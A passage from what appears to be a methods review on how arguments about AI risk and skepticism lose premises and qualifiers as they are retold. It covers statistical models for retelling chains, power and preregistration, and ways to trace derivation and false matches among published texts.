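$$\frac{0.10^2}{T} + \frac{0.20^2}{TC}.$$

The first part comes from the choice of texts and the second from differences between chains. The two sides use separate texts and chains, so their variances add up. The standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is therefore

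$$SE = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.10^2}{T} + \frac{0.20^2}{TC}\right)}.$$

For one text with 100 chains per side, this is $\sqrt{2(0.01 + 0.0004)} \approx 0.144$. For ten texts with ten chains each, it is $\sqrt{2(0.001 + 0.0004)} \approx 0.053$. Every design in the table needs 1,000 participants.

| Texts per side | Chains per text | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.144 |
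| 5 | 20 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.032 |

With one text per side, the standard error cannot fall below 0.141, no matter how many chains the researcher runs. A researcher who ignored differences between texts would calculate a standard error of 0.028. Even if risk and skeptical arguments survived equally well on average, that researcher would find a significant difference about 70 percent of the time.

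Language models make this mistake tempting because it is easy to generate another thousand chains from the same text. Ghafouri and Ferrara's 100 chains per text show precisely what happened to each text, but not what would happen to similar texts. Winter and Grice describe a similar habit in speech research, where experiments with more repetitions of each word tended to use fewer words. They recommend adding items and participants instead of repetitions. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* extends this advice to replications, which should use new stimuli and often more of them.

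One chain per text gives the smallest standard error in the table, but the researcher would have to write and match 200 texts and couldn't separate differences between texts from differences between chains. Twenty texts with five chains each is more practical. If the texts come in matched pairs, the analysis can include a term for each pair to remove any variation the two texts share.

### A mixed model

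A mixed model estimates average patterns, called fixed effects, together with the variation between groups such as texts and chains, called random effects. Let $y_{kct}$ be retention at step $t$ in chain $c$ from text $k$, and let $S_k$ be 1 for a risk text and 0 for a skeptical one. The model is

$$y_{kct} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_k + \beta_2(t-1) + \beta_3 S_k(t-1) + u_k + u'_k(t-1) + v_c + v'_c(t-1) + e_{kct}.$$

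| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Average retention of skeptical texts in the first retelling |
| $\beta_1 S_k$ | How much higher or lower risk texts score in the first retelling |
| $\beta_2(t-1)$ | Change in the retention of skeptical texts with each further step |
| $\beta_3 S_k(t-1)$ | The interaction of side and step: how much faster or slower risk texts change |
| $u_k$ and $u'_k(t-1)$ | How text $k$ differs from others on its side, at first and in its rate of change |
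| $v_c$ and $v'_c(t-1)$ | How chain $c$ differs from other chains from the same text, in the same two ways |
| $e_{kct}$ | Whatever is left, such as one careless reteller or a scoring mistake |

The data points exclude the source text because its retention is always 1. If $\beta_0$ is 0.80, $\beta_1$ is −0.05, $\beta_2$ is −0.08 and $\beta_3$ is −0.02, retention falls between the first and fifth retellings from 0.80 to 0.48 for skeptical texts and from 0.75 to 0.35 for risk texts. The gap between them grows from 5 percentage points to 13.

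Researchers often leave out the random slopes, $u'_k$ and $v'_c$, which assumes that every text on a side, and every chain, loses content at the same rate. Winter and Grice warn that this can make results look too certain. In *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* (Woźniak, Charbonneau and Knoblich, 2026), 18 chains of ten people passed on the percentages of villagers with various traits, both in their "own" village and in a village of "strangers". For positive and neutral traits, the percentages fell faster for the strangers. The model let the trend vary between chains but assumed that the difference in trend between the two villages was the same in every chain. It therefore tested this difference with 360 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information, even though there were only 18 chains. The reported p-values of 0.01 and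 below 0.001 may well be too small.

Sometimes the software cannot find stable estimates for so many terms, especially when there are few texts or chains. Woźniak and colleagues ran into this problem and removed the terms for individual participants. Researchers studying AI arguments should decide beforehand what order to remove terms in, leaving the terms for differences between texts until last.

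A straight line also fits badly if most of the loss comes early. The autism researchers used the logarithm of a person's position in the chain, so that each further step mattered less. In their model, the fictional story lost about 3.7 of its 30 details between the first and second person in non-autistic chains, but only about one between the fifth and sixth. Winter and Wieling's *How to analyze linguistic change using mixed models* introduces more flexible curves for steps within chains. Random effects do not fully capture the resemblance between neighboring steps, so the analyst should check whether the residuals at neighboring steps are still correlated.

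### A survival model for single units

A survival model follows each unit separately, whereas average retention treats all units alike. The model estimates the probability $p$ that a unit present at one step is still present at the next. These probabilities multiply, as in the formula for retention over several steps. If $p$ is 0.85 at every step, $0.85^5$, or about 44 percent, of the units survive five steps. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.85, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.97 also give about 44 percent, but most of the loss then occurs at the first step.

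| Step | Surviving with constant loss | Surviving with early loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Someone who saw only the last row and assumed constant loss would overestimate retention after one step by 25 percentage points. They would also predict that 20 percent of units survive ten steps, whereas 38 percent would survive under the second pattern if its last probability continued. *Copying fidelity of functional and non-functional features in ni-Vanuatu children* avoids this assumption by estimating a separate probability for each step as children copied the building blocks of a marble run in chains of up to six. It assumes only that the probabilities all change in the same direction along the chain.

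A constant loss rate can also fit badly because some units are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of the units have a 0.95 chance of surviving each step and half have a 0.60 chance. At the first step, 78 percent survive. By the fifth step, most of the units with the lower chance are gone, and 90 percent of the remaining units survive that step. Loss has slowed even though no unit's chance has changed. Source attributions may be among the units that are easily lost. In *It happened to a friend of a friend*, people who received a rumor attributed to a credible friend of a friend passed on such an attribution in 79 of 175 cases, or 45 percent. At that rate, only about 2 percent of attributions would survive five steps.

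A suitable model for AI arguments is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_t + \gamma_{\text{type}} + \delta S_k + \text{random effects for text, chain and unit}.$$

The left side turns a probability into a number that can take any value, which keeps the model's predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The first term gives each step its own level, the second allows qualifiers to be lost more often than premises, and $\delta$ is the difference between risk and skeptical texts. An interaction between side and type would show whether risk arguments are especially likely to lose qualifiers. The model follows a unit only until its first loss, so researchers have to analyze restored units separately.

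### Testing for an attractor

Certainty can rise or fall, so it needs a different model. Let $y_t$ be a version's certainty on a scale from 0 to 10, and let

$$y_{t+1} = a + b\,y_t + \text{error}.$$

If $b$ lies between 0 and 1, the attractor is at $a/(1-b)$, and $b$ is the share of the distance to it that remains after each step. With $a = 1.8$ and $b = 0.6$, the attractor is at $1.8/0.4 = 4.5$. A text that starts at 8 moves to $1.8 + 0.6 \times 8 = 6.6$, and one that starts at 2 moves to $1.8 + 0.6 \times 2 = 3.0$. Without random error, they continue as follows:

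| Step | Confident text | Cautious text |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 6.60 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.76 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 5.26 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 4.18 |
| 5 | 4.77 | 4.31 |

Perez and colleagues checked their straight-line method by estimating attractors from the first ten steps alone and comparing them with the texts at step 50. They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and text property. But for two Llama models, the final positivity scores had two peaks, which a single attractor cannot describe.

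Woźniak and colleagues found four clusters in their final data. In one, both villages' percentages were near 50, and in another, both were near 13. In the other two, one village was near 57 and the other near 11. The overall average was about 35, which was not the center of any cluster. Researchers should therefore plot the final versions before they report an attractor.

A control experiment showed that the general fall in those percentages had little to do with villages. Participants had passed on each number by marking a point on a line, and when 30 other people marked random numbers on the same line, they placed numbers below 50 too low. In a retelling chain, only the text goes to the next person, so errors in certainty scores do not build up this way, but they can still look like convergence.

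Suppose the true certainty of a set of texts has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the retellings change nothing. Texts with very high scores will include some that got a lucky error, and the next score will usually be lower. The slope that links the first score to the second is

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.8.$$

Texts that first score 8 will therefore average $5 + 0.8 \times 3 = 7.4$ the next time, and texts that first score 2 will average 2.6. The researcher would see an attractor at 5 that does not exist.

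Repeated scoring reduces the problem. If four coders score each text independently and the researcher averages their scores, the slope rises to $4/(4 + 0.25) \approx 0.94$. Running the same LLM judge four times helps less, because it may repeat its mistakes. Researchers can also correct the slope by dividing it by the correlation between two independent scorings. In the example, both would be 0.8, so the corrected slope would be 1, meaning no convergence. If researchers select texts for their extreme scores, they should score them again and use the new scores as the starting point. They can also mix unchanged copies of the source texts in with the retellings. If the copies seem to converge too, the scoring is causing the apparent convergence.

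### Power and published sample sizes

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that conventional power calculations are unsuitable when the stimuli are a sample. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people each responding to 40 words. That figure does not apply to chains in which each person retells one text.

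Simulation is more flexible. The researcher chooses plausible values for the difference between the sides and for the variation between texts, chains and scores, then has a computer generate a set of invented results and fit the planned model to it. The share of significant results over a thousand repetitions is the estimated power. A formula using the standard deviations above gives a rough estimate of the sample size needed. Detecting a 10-point difference in retention with 80 percent power requires about 23 texts per side with ten chains each, or 2,300 people. Using 30 texts per side with five chains each reduces this to 1,500 people.

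The results of a power simulation depend on its assumptions, so it is wise to simulate several values for every uncertain quantity. The autism researchers took the effects from the earlier study, reduced them by a third to be cautious, and found that more than 45 chains would give 95 percent power. But the earlier study's nine chains were too few to estimate how much the rate of loss varies between chains, so the researchers left that variation out of their simulation. Woźniak and colleagues left it out too. Both simulations probably overstated power as a result.

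Oliveira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?*, made the more basic mistake of planning their sample size as if people in the same chain were independent. They calculated that they needed 327 independent people, divided by the four people in each chain, and rounded up to 21 chains for each of four texts, or 336 people in total. At a within-chain correlation of 0.5, those 336 people would be equivalent to about 134 independent people for comparing average scores. The published plan also mentions eight chains per text in one place and 16 in another, and its statistical model has a term for participants but none for chains.

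| Study | Starting material | Chains | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* | Two passages | 54 | 6 |
| Woźniak and colleagues | Percentages for 21 traits | 18 | 10 |
| Oliveira and colleagues (planned) | Four versions of one text | 32, 64 or 84 | 4 |
| Perez and colleagues | 20 texts | 100 per model and task | 50 |

None of the human studies in this table used more than a few unrelated texts. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* used 21 stories, with several three-person chains for each, but the stories were variations on only three plots. *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information* had 155 participants but treated its stories as fixed effects, which limits its conclusions to those stories. A study comparing risk arguments with skeptical arguments in general needs far more texts than chain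 experiments with people usually use.

### Choosing the main outcomes in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. It is especially useful here because one set of retellings yields many measures. If a researcher tests ten unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. Two primary outcomes are enough for a first study, such as the differences between the sides in retention at step five and in the share of qualifiers missing from surviving claims. Testing each at 2.5 percent keeps the overall risk of a false positive at about 5 percent. The tests should be two-sided, since either side's arguments might be more fragile.

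The plan must also say how the model will treat steps. Woźniak and colleagues had planned to treat them as separate categories, and in that analysis the difference between the villages did not change significantly from step to step (p = 0.30). After seeing that the trends were roughly straight, they fitted lines instead, and the differences for positive and neutral traits appeared. The change was reasonable, because a straight-line model is better at detecting a steady trend, and they reported both analyses. If they had published only the second, readers could not have known that the finding depended on how the model treated steps.

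### Claims of "no difference"

To claim that risk and skeptical arguments survive equally well, researchers need an equivalence test, which the rumor experiment lacked. If they treat differences of up to 10 percentage points in retention as too small to matter, the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference must lie between −0.10 and 0.10. With ten texts per side and ten chains each, the interval extends about 0.092 either way, so the study could show equivalence only if the observed difference were within 0.01 of zero. Even with no true difference, this would happen only about 12 percent of the time. About 25 texts per side would raise the chance to 80 percent.

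An alternative is the Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, here one with a difference and one without. The autism researchers reported factors of 7.9 for the fictional passage and 125 for the factual one in favor of the model without differences between types of chain, which is evidence of similarity. They also called the effect of telling participants about one another's diagnoses "negligible", but the factors for the model without that effect were 0.85 and 0.41. Values below 1 favor the other model, so these were weak evidence that the information did affect retelling.

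### Dropouts

If each participant has a 5 percent chance of dropping out and nobody replaces them, only 77 percent of five-step chains will be complete. A mixed model can use the steps completed before a chain broke, and a survival model can count a unit as present up to that point. Both methods give misleading results if people are more likely to drop out when they receive a garbled version, because the chains that continue tend to be the less garbled ones.

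Researchers should report the number of broken chains for each side and calculate how much the missing data could change the average. Suppose 90 of 100 risk chains reach step five with an average retention of 0.50. The average for all 100 would be 0.45 if the ten missing versions had retained nothing, and 0.55 if they had retained everything. When the difference between the sides is smaller than this range, the broken chains alone could explain it.

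Replacing a chain can bias the results too. The autism researchers reran one chain partly because its first participant had recalled unusually little, and Woźniak and colleagues excluded six people whose answers were off by more than 10 percentage points on average. A study that excludes data on such grounds should also report its results with those data restored, wherever the chain allows it.

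## Tracing arguments through published texts

In a chain experiment, the software records which version each person read. No such record exists for newspaper columns and forum posts, so a researcher measuring real retellings has to work out which text derives from which. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (Wright, 2022) divides this kind of work into two steps: finding texts that discuss the same information, then measuring how the information changes between them. If two texts are matched by mistake, the differences between them will look like distortion.

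For arguments, the full procedure has six steps:

1. **Define the argument.** Choose a dated source text and list its units.
2. **Assemble dated texts.** Include some from before the source text appeared.
3. **Find candidate passages** that might retell the argument.
4. **Establish derivation.** Decide which candidates come from the source text, and through which other texts.
5. **Sample pairs** of source and retelling.
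6. **Score the pairs** with the same unit codes as in the chain experiments.

The search in step 3 should not use the units that coders will score in step 6. If a passage has to state the argument's conclusion to become a candidate, every retelling in the sample will appear to keep the conclusion. It is safer to search for the author's name, the title, unusual phrases and the general topic.

### Evidence that one text derives from another

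The table ranks four kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A column prints a sentence from the source text | The writer may have found it quoted elsewhere |
| Citation or link | A forum post links to the source text | The writer may not have read it |
| Distinctive wording | An article mentions a "Doomsday Computer", Pinker's phrase | The phrase may have spread beyond its source |
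| Topical similarity | An article says that people could switch off a dangerous AI | Many people think of this independently |

A citation doesn't show that the writer worked from the original. Chen and colleagues found that scientists tend to report a paper less accurately when they also cite an intermediary that cites it, especially if the intermediary's own report is poor. In a well-known case, writers used a short 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital patients as evidence that prescribing opioids was safe in general. More than 600 publications had cited the letter by 2017, and fewer than 20 percent of them mentioned the hospital setting. Many of the writers may have taken the claim from one another rather than from the letter.

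A link also doesn't show whether the retelling is accurate. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compares web-searching language models' answers with the pages they cite. It rates support on a five-level scale because a yes-or-no judgment would miss answers that drop a crucial qualifier from a claim or put the claim in a context that changes its meaning.

The type of evidence can also affect measured retention. A quoted sentence is an exact copy, so a sample of quotations will look faithful. Researchers should report retention separately for each type of evidence.

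Topical similarity is a poor guide because texts on the same subject can make different claims. In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Dustin Wright and colleagues give two examples from science news. In one, a sentence from a paper and a sentence from a news story both discussed erythritol, a sweetener, and belly fat. An embedding model gave them a similarity of 0.88, but human raters gave them the lowest score for shared information, 1 out of 5. In the other, two sentences about men who first offended as adults had a similarity of 0.38, but the raters scored them 4.4.

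Current software does better but still makes many mistakes. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a competition to find the scientific paper that a social media post mentions without linking to it. A system scores 1 if it ranks the right paper first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to fifth place. In *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), matching words scored about 0.50 on English posts, and an embedding model did only slightly better. Most of the rise to about 0.64 came from having a language model reorder the candidates. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which averaged 0.76 across posts in English, French and German.

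These scores come from an easier task than tracing an argument, because the right paper was always among the 10,000 candidates. The true source of an AI argument may be missing from the collection, and a system that always returns its best guess will then return the wrong source. In the winning system's last stage, a language model picks the candidate that best supports the post. If a retelling reverses its source's claim, the source doesn't support it, so this stage could reject the true source and choose an unrelated text that agrees with the retelling.

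### Shared errors

Editors of ancient texts often have many handwritten copies and no original. They work out how the copies are related by comparing mistakes. Two copies that share a correct passage could each have taken it from the original. If they share an unusual mistake, probably one was made from the other, or both were made from a lost copy that contained the mistake.

The same reasoning works for arguments. Suppose two articles retell the risk text and both say humanity could lose control "within seven years", a timeframe that isn't in the source text. The later article may have copied the earlier one, or both may have used a third. Either way, probably only one writer invented the timeframe, but a researcher who compared each article only with the source text would count two independent additions.

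Differences between versions of a source help in the same way. For instance, an article that gives experts' probability of catastrophe as 0.4 to 5 percent is more likely to come from the blog version of AI Impacts' list, or from a source that version used, than from the wiki version.

Physicists have used shared errors to study how scientists cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined a physics paper with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained misprints. Only 45 of the misprints were different from one another, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. If everyone who made a new mistake had consulted the original, and everyone who repeated an old one had not, the share of citers who consulted it would be

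$$\frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23.$$

This is an upper bound, since people can also make new mistakes while copying a reference. A fuller model, in which some citers copy from earlier papers and anyone can add a misprint, gives 0.22 or 0.17 depending on its assumptions. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that only about 20 percent of citers read the original. That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because someone can copy a reference and still read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury mention this but consider it rare.

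They also say that two people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the same one-digit mistake in a four-digit page number. But there are only $4 \times 9 = 36$ ways to get one digit wrong, and some slips are more common than others. Coincidence is still a poor explanation for 78 identical mistakes among 196, but researchers have to ask how easily two people could make the same change. Many writers could independently turn "some experts argue" into "experts agree". A shared misspelling of a name, or a shared detail such as "within seven years", is much better evidence of copying.

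A shared error alone doesn't identify the common source. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss a study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a famous book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. Thirty-four of the papers (23 percent) repeated the mistake. Broadus assumed that their authors had copied it from the book, but Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that many probably copied both references from a third source.

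### What false links cost

A false link pairs a source text with a passage that doesn't derive from it. The passage may still contain a few of the same units by coincidence. If $f$ is the share of false pairs, $R$ is retention in true pairs and $R_0$ is the average score of false pairs, the measured retention is

$$M = (1-f)R + fR_0.$$

If 20 percent of pairs are false matches that score 0.2, and true pairs score 0.7, measured retention is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$. Matching mistakes therefore account for 0.10 of the apparent loss. If 40 percent of the skeptical pairs are false but only 20 percent of the risk pairs are, the skeptical score falls to 0.50, and the risk argument appears to be retained better even though both are retained equally well.

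Researchers can estimate $f$ and $R_0$ from texts published before the source. None of these texts can derive from the source, so every match the search finds among them is false. Suppose the search finds 30 matches in the year before publication and 150 in the year after. If people wrote about the subject equally often in both years, about 30 of the 150 later matches, or 20 percent, are probably false. If coverage doubled after publication, the expected number of false matches is about 60. The average retention score of the 30 earlier matches gives an estimate of $R_0$. With $f$ and $R_0$ both at 0.2, an observed retention of 0.60 is corrected to $(0.60 - 0.04)/0.8 = 0.70$.

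Stricter matching reduces false links but can discard the most distorted retellings. Suppose half of all true retellings keep 80 percent of the units and half keep 40 percent, so average retention is 0.60. If the search finds 90 percent of the faithful half and 40 percent of the distorted half, retention in the sample is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 + 0.4} \approx 0.68.$$

### Evidence from science news

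The largest studies of published retellings compare scientific papers with reports about them. Dustin Wright and colleagues started with 17,668 papers, along with 41,388 news articles and 733,755 tweets that the tracking service Altmetric had linked to them. They still had to match individual sentences in the reports with sentences in the papers. Software picked out sentences that stated results or conclusions, which gave 45.7 million possible pairs for the news articles alone.

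The researchers sampled pairs across a wide range of text similarity to include cases where similarity was misleading. People with degrees in relevant fields rated 3,600 pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). Their agreement was moderate, with an alpha between 0.52 and 0.57. Software labeled another 2,400 obvious cases. A model trained on these ratings then compared 1.1 million pairs of news and paper sentences. Press releases and science magazines stayed closer to the papers than general news did. On Twitter, organizations stayed closer than individuals, while verified users and those with many followers departed further from them. A study of AI arguments should therefore compare the same kinds of outlet on each side.

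Wührl and colleagues used this collection to find out what had changed. They had people label 800 pairs, each containing a sentence from a paper and a news or Twitter version of the same finding. The type of causal claim changed in 54 percent of pairs, for instance from a correlation to a cause, and the level of certainty changed in 60 percent. Certainty rose in 33 percent of pairs, about equally often in news and tweets. Of the tweets, 67 percent were more general than the paper, as were 43 percent of the news reports and 49 percent of all reports.

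These percentages don't describe science reporting as a whole because of how Wührl and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept only pairs with a matching score above 4, which excluded reports that had changed too much to be matched to their source and makes distortion look rarer than it is. They also removed almost identical pairs, which excluded many accurate reports and makes distortion look more common than it is.

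Coder agreement was also low, with a kappa of about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality. For causality and certainty, people labeled each text separately and the researchers compared the labels, so an unchanged claim could count as changed because different people had read it differently. Combining several people's labels removes some of this noise, but probably not all.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* suggests that the method strongly affects the result. It used news pairs from the same collection, but a language model compared the two texts side by side and could answer that there was no clear difference. By this measure, certainty changed in 23.9 percent of the human-written reports, far below 60 percent. The two studies selected different pairs, so noise may explain only part of the gap. Side-by-side comparison is hard for people too, and the 129 who did it agreed only weakly, with an alpha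 of about 0.25. A study of AI arguments should still use it, with the texts unlabeled and in random order, and should include identical pairs to show how often coders see a change that isn't there.

In the same study, language models rewrote the paper sentences as news, and certainty changed in 44 to 75 percent of cases. The journalists had different information and goals, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between people and models. They are still a reason to analyse recent texts separately, since more of those texts may be machine-written.

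### Which sentence is the source?

Dustin Wright and colleagues found that journalists tended to understate the certainty of findings from abstracts and overstate that of findings from limitations sections. Much of this is probably because abstracts usually present findings confidently and limitations sections are full of caveats, so a report has more room to weaken the first and strengthen the second. Journalists may also leave out limitations, and scientists may write differently in each section.

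A single report can seem both more and less certain than its source, depending on which passage it is compared with. Suppose an abstract says that a drug "reduces pain", the limitations section says that it "may reduce pain", and a newspaper says that it "probably reduces pain". The newspaper is less certain than the abstract and more certain than the limitations section. An AI researcher might likewise state a risk boldly in a book's introduction and qualify it in a later chapter. Researchers measuring these changes have to either choose the source passage before anyone looks at the retellings or score each retelling against both passages.

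The result also depends on the software that measured certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* tested similar tools, which score one text at a time, on sentences whose certainty the researchers had deliberately changed. The tools often missed the change because they gave nearly every text a high score.

Chen and colleagues reused the measure of shared information in their study of citations. For each citation, they treated the best-matching sentence in the cited paper as the source. This gives citing writers the benefit of the doubt, but it can hide distortion. If a writer misreports the paper's main conclusion, the software may match the writer's claim to a minor sentence that happens to have the same meaning.

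### Collections for AI risk arguments

**News archives** are large and include publication dates, but the articles seldom link to the arguments they report, and many are hard to obtain. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched for English-language coverage of AI in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. After removing news aggregators and press-release sites, they had 178,172 URLs. They could download only 31,252 of the articles (17.5 percent) because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

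Forums are the best place to establish which version of an argument came from which. Posts have dates, often link to what they answer, and sometimes go through an argument premise by premise. But forum writers know the debate well, and their retellings may be more careful than most people's. They can also edit old posts, so the researcher needs archived copies.

**Podcast transcripts** record speech, which other collections largely miss. But guests seldom name their sources, and many are retelling their own arguments. The catalog in *Why They Disagree* can help researchers find relevant passages in the transcripts.

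**Policy documents** often have footnotes and public drafts, which make changes easy to follow. Several people may have negotiated the wording, so a missing qualifier could be the result of a political compromise.

A researcher can treat an **argument list** as a retelling of the proponents' statements it links to. For example, they can compare AI Impacts' numbered premises with the statements of the people it names. However, a link shows only that the premises and the statement share a topic, because AI Impacts may have written the premises first and looked for supporters afterwards.

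### What counts of topics and frames miss

Two large studies have mapped public discussion of AI, but neither was designed to follow arguments. Allaham and colleagues had a language model summarize the harms that each article reported and sort them into seven categories. In the final sample, 20 percent of the American articles reported a risk in the category for failures and limitations of AI systems. Within that category, left-leaning outlets discussed chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning ones discussed AI annihilating humanity. Only the annihilation of humanity is the conclusion of an argument about catastrophe, and the count doesn't show whether the articles gave any reasons for it. None of the seven categories covers the claim that a danger is overstated.

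Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets. To find frames, the patterns people use to interpret a subject, they used software to group words that appear in similar contexts. The words closest to the "Existential Risk" group were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". "AI could wipe out humanity" and "AI could never wipe out humanity" would both fit this group. Before grouping words, the software removed very common ones, and lists of such words usually include "not", "so" and "because". For newspapers, it kept only text within two sentences of an AI term, an average of 84 words from articles that averaged 789, so a premise three sentences from the nearest AI term would be lost.

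Anthis and colleagues present their word groups as building blocks, so none of this is a fault in the original studies. Word counts can help a researcher decide where to look and how many texts to take from each kind of outlet. But if mentions of existential risk double, the argument behind them may have become more complete, lost all its premises or stayed the same.

### Missing and misleading retellings

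Published texts omit most conversations, including some that people described in 57 interviews by Anthis and colleagues. One person who worked with AI told relatives, "I just sell data." Another mentioned software engineering and a laptop, because several uncles did similar work. An unrecorded conversation can also occur between two published texts. If a columnist heard the risk argument from a friend who had read the original, the column looks like a first retelling but is a second one. Researchers should therefore describe the result as retention per published link and not compare it directly with retention per step in a chain.

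The texts that remain are also a selected group, because editors reject some, readers ignore others, and websites delete old pages. If short, alarming versions attract more readers, they will dominate a search of popular articles even if most writers produced careful ones. As a precaution, researchers can save texts as they appear, including those with few readers, and compare popular and obscure versions from the same month. If both have lost the same qualifiers, the loss probably happened in the writing. If only the popular ones have lost them, selection by readers or editors better explains the loss.

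Some matching texts have no common source. Many people could independently think of the skeptical argument that a dangerous machine can be switched off, but fewer would come up with a detailed argument about why AI systems would seek power. Researchers could therefore find more false links between skeptical texts than between risk texts, so they should estimate the rate of false links separately for each side.

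Authors also change arguments on purpose, for instance when progress in AI makes a premise outdated. Coders can mark a change as a revision if the author explains it, cites newer evidence or says the old view was wrong. It is best to compare each retelling with the latest version the original author had published by then, and to report results both with and without marked revisions.

### A study of two arguments

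A public debate with a dated transcript is a good starting point for comparing one risk argument with one skeptical argument, because both appear on the same day before the same audience. Suppose one speaker argues that competition will give badly designed AI systems control of the future, and the other argues that people will notice the danger and switch the systems off. A study could proceed as follows:

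1. **Fix the source texts.** Two researchers choose one passage from each speaker, of similar length, and list the units. They also collect each speaker's earlier versions, since a later writer may have used a book or interview instead.
2. **Collect texts** from the year before the debate and the two years after it. Include news, forum posts, podcast transcripts and policy documents. Count a news agency's story only once, however many newspapers printed it.
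3. **Search equally for both sides.** Use the debate's title, the speakers' names, the same number of distinctive phrases for each argument, and a similarity search with the same threshold.
4. **Judge derivation.** Researchers who will not score the retellings record the evidence for each link. They use dates and shared errors to group texts that probably have a common intermediary.
5. **Sample from every type of evidence,** taking no more than two texts from each group.
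6. **Score the pairs.** Coders compare each retelling with the debate passage and, where there is a likely intermediary, with that text too. They don't see the outlet, the date or the evidence for the link.
7. **Correct for false links,** using the matches from the year before the debate that don't derive from the speakers' earlier versions.

The researcher has to weight the sample to match the collection. Suppose 200 retellings on one side quote or link to the debate and have an average retention of 0.70, while 800 are connected only by wording or similarity and have an average of 0.50. A sample with 50 from each group would average 0.60, but the figure for all 1,000 is

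$$\frac{200 \times 0.70 + 800 \times 0.50}{1000} = 0.54.$$

The main comparison between the arguments should use retellings that quote or link to the debate, because these are the least likely to be matched to it by mistake. If the skeptical argument loses more content both in these retellings and in the full sample, mistaken matches are unlikely to be the cause. If the difference appears only among texts matched by similarity, the researcher should first check whether those texts derive from the debate.

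## What the results could show about public and expert debate

If a well-run study found that skeptical arguments lose more of their premises in retelling than risk arguments do, people who follow the AI debate would learn that the skeptical arguments they hear second-hand are more likely to be missing premises. The finding would not show which side is right, and the loss might have nothing to do with skepticism. The table lists six possible results, what each would support, and a rival explanation for each.

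| Result | What it would support | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides lose premises equally | Retelling shortens AI arguments whichever side they take | The study was too small to detect a difference |
| One side loses more | People who hear that side second-hand get less of its reasoning | Its arguments have more premises, or more of the kind that speakers leave unstated |
| Claims grow more alarming | Retellers favor threats | Retellers make every claim more certain, and the sample contains more warnings than reassurances |
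| Claims grow more moderate | Versions move towards an attractor in the middle | Coding errors inflated the extreme scores at the start |
| Experts retell better than the public | Expertise helps people pass on arguments accurately | Experts fill gaps from memory |
| Chains and published texts disagree | Editors, audiences or selection affect what survives outside the laboratory | Researchers matched published texts to the wrong sources |

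Most of the rival explanations can be tested. If "unlikely" becomes "impossible" in skeptical texts as often as "could" becomes "will" in risk texts, retellers favor certainty over alarm. Differences in the number of premises need particular care because, on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on more premises even after Koçak and colleagues controlled for topic, date, and the speaker's profession and gender.

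When retelling chains and published texts show the same result, the evidence is stronger than either would provide alone, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Graeber and colleagues support their account of how information about reliability gets lost with experiments, everyday conversations and economic news on television. In all three, little prompts speakers to mention how reliable a claim is.

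### Four separate claims

A drift study measures whether a text changed. Researchers would need other evidence to show that readers' beliefs changed, that the argument became worse, or that its conclusion is false.

A text can change a great deal as it is retold, with little effect on readers' opinions about the issue. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, readers found the relayed campus debate much less balanced, but their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed.

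A retelling can also be faithful to a bad argument. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* traced 41 medical trials from the scientific article to the news, looking for "spin", or misleading presentation of the results. Seventeen of the abstracts contained spin, and in 16 of those cases the press release and the news repeated it. Of the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, only three had spin in the press release. A coder comparing the news with the 17 misleading abstracts would have rated most of the coverage as faithful.

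Conversely, a changed argument can be an improvement. Swoboda and colleagues reject the Distraction Argument as a general claim, but accept that talk of existential risk could distract people if it is abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. Someone who retells the argument with those conditions makes a weaker claim, which the unit codes would record as a loss of fidelity. By Swoboda and colleagues' reasoning, though, that claim is easier to defend.

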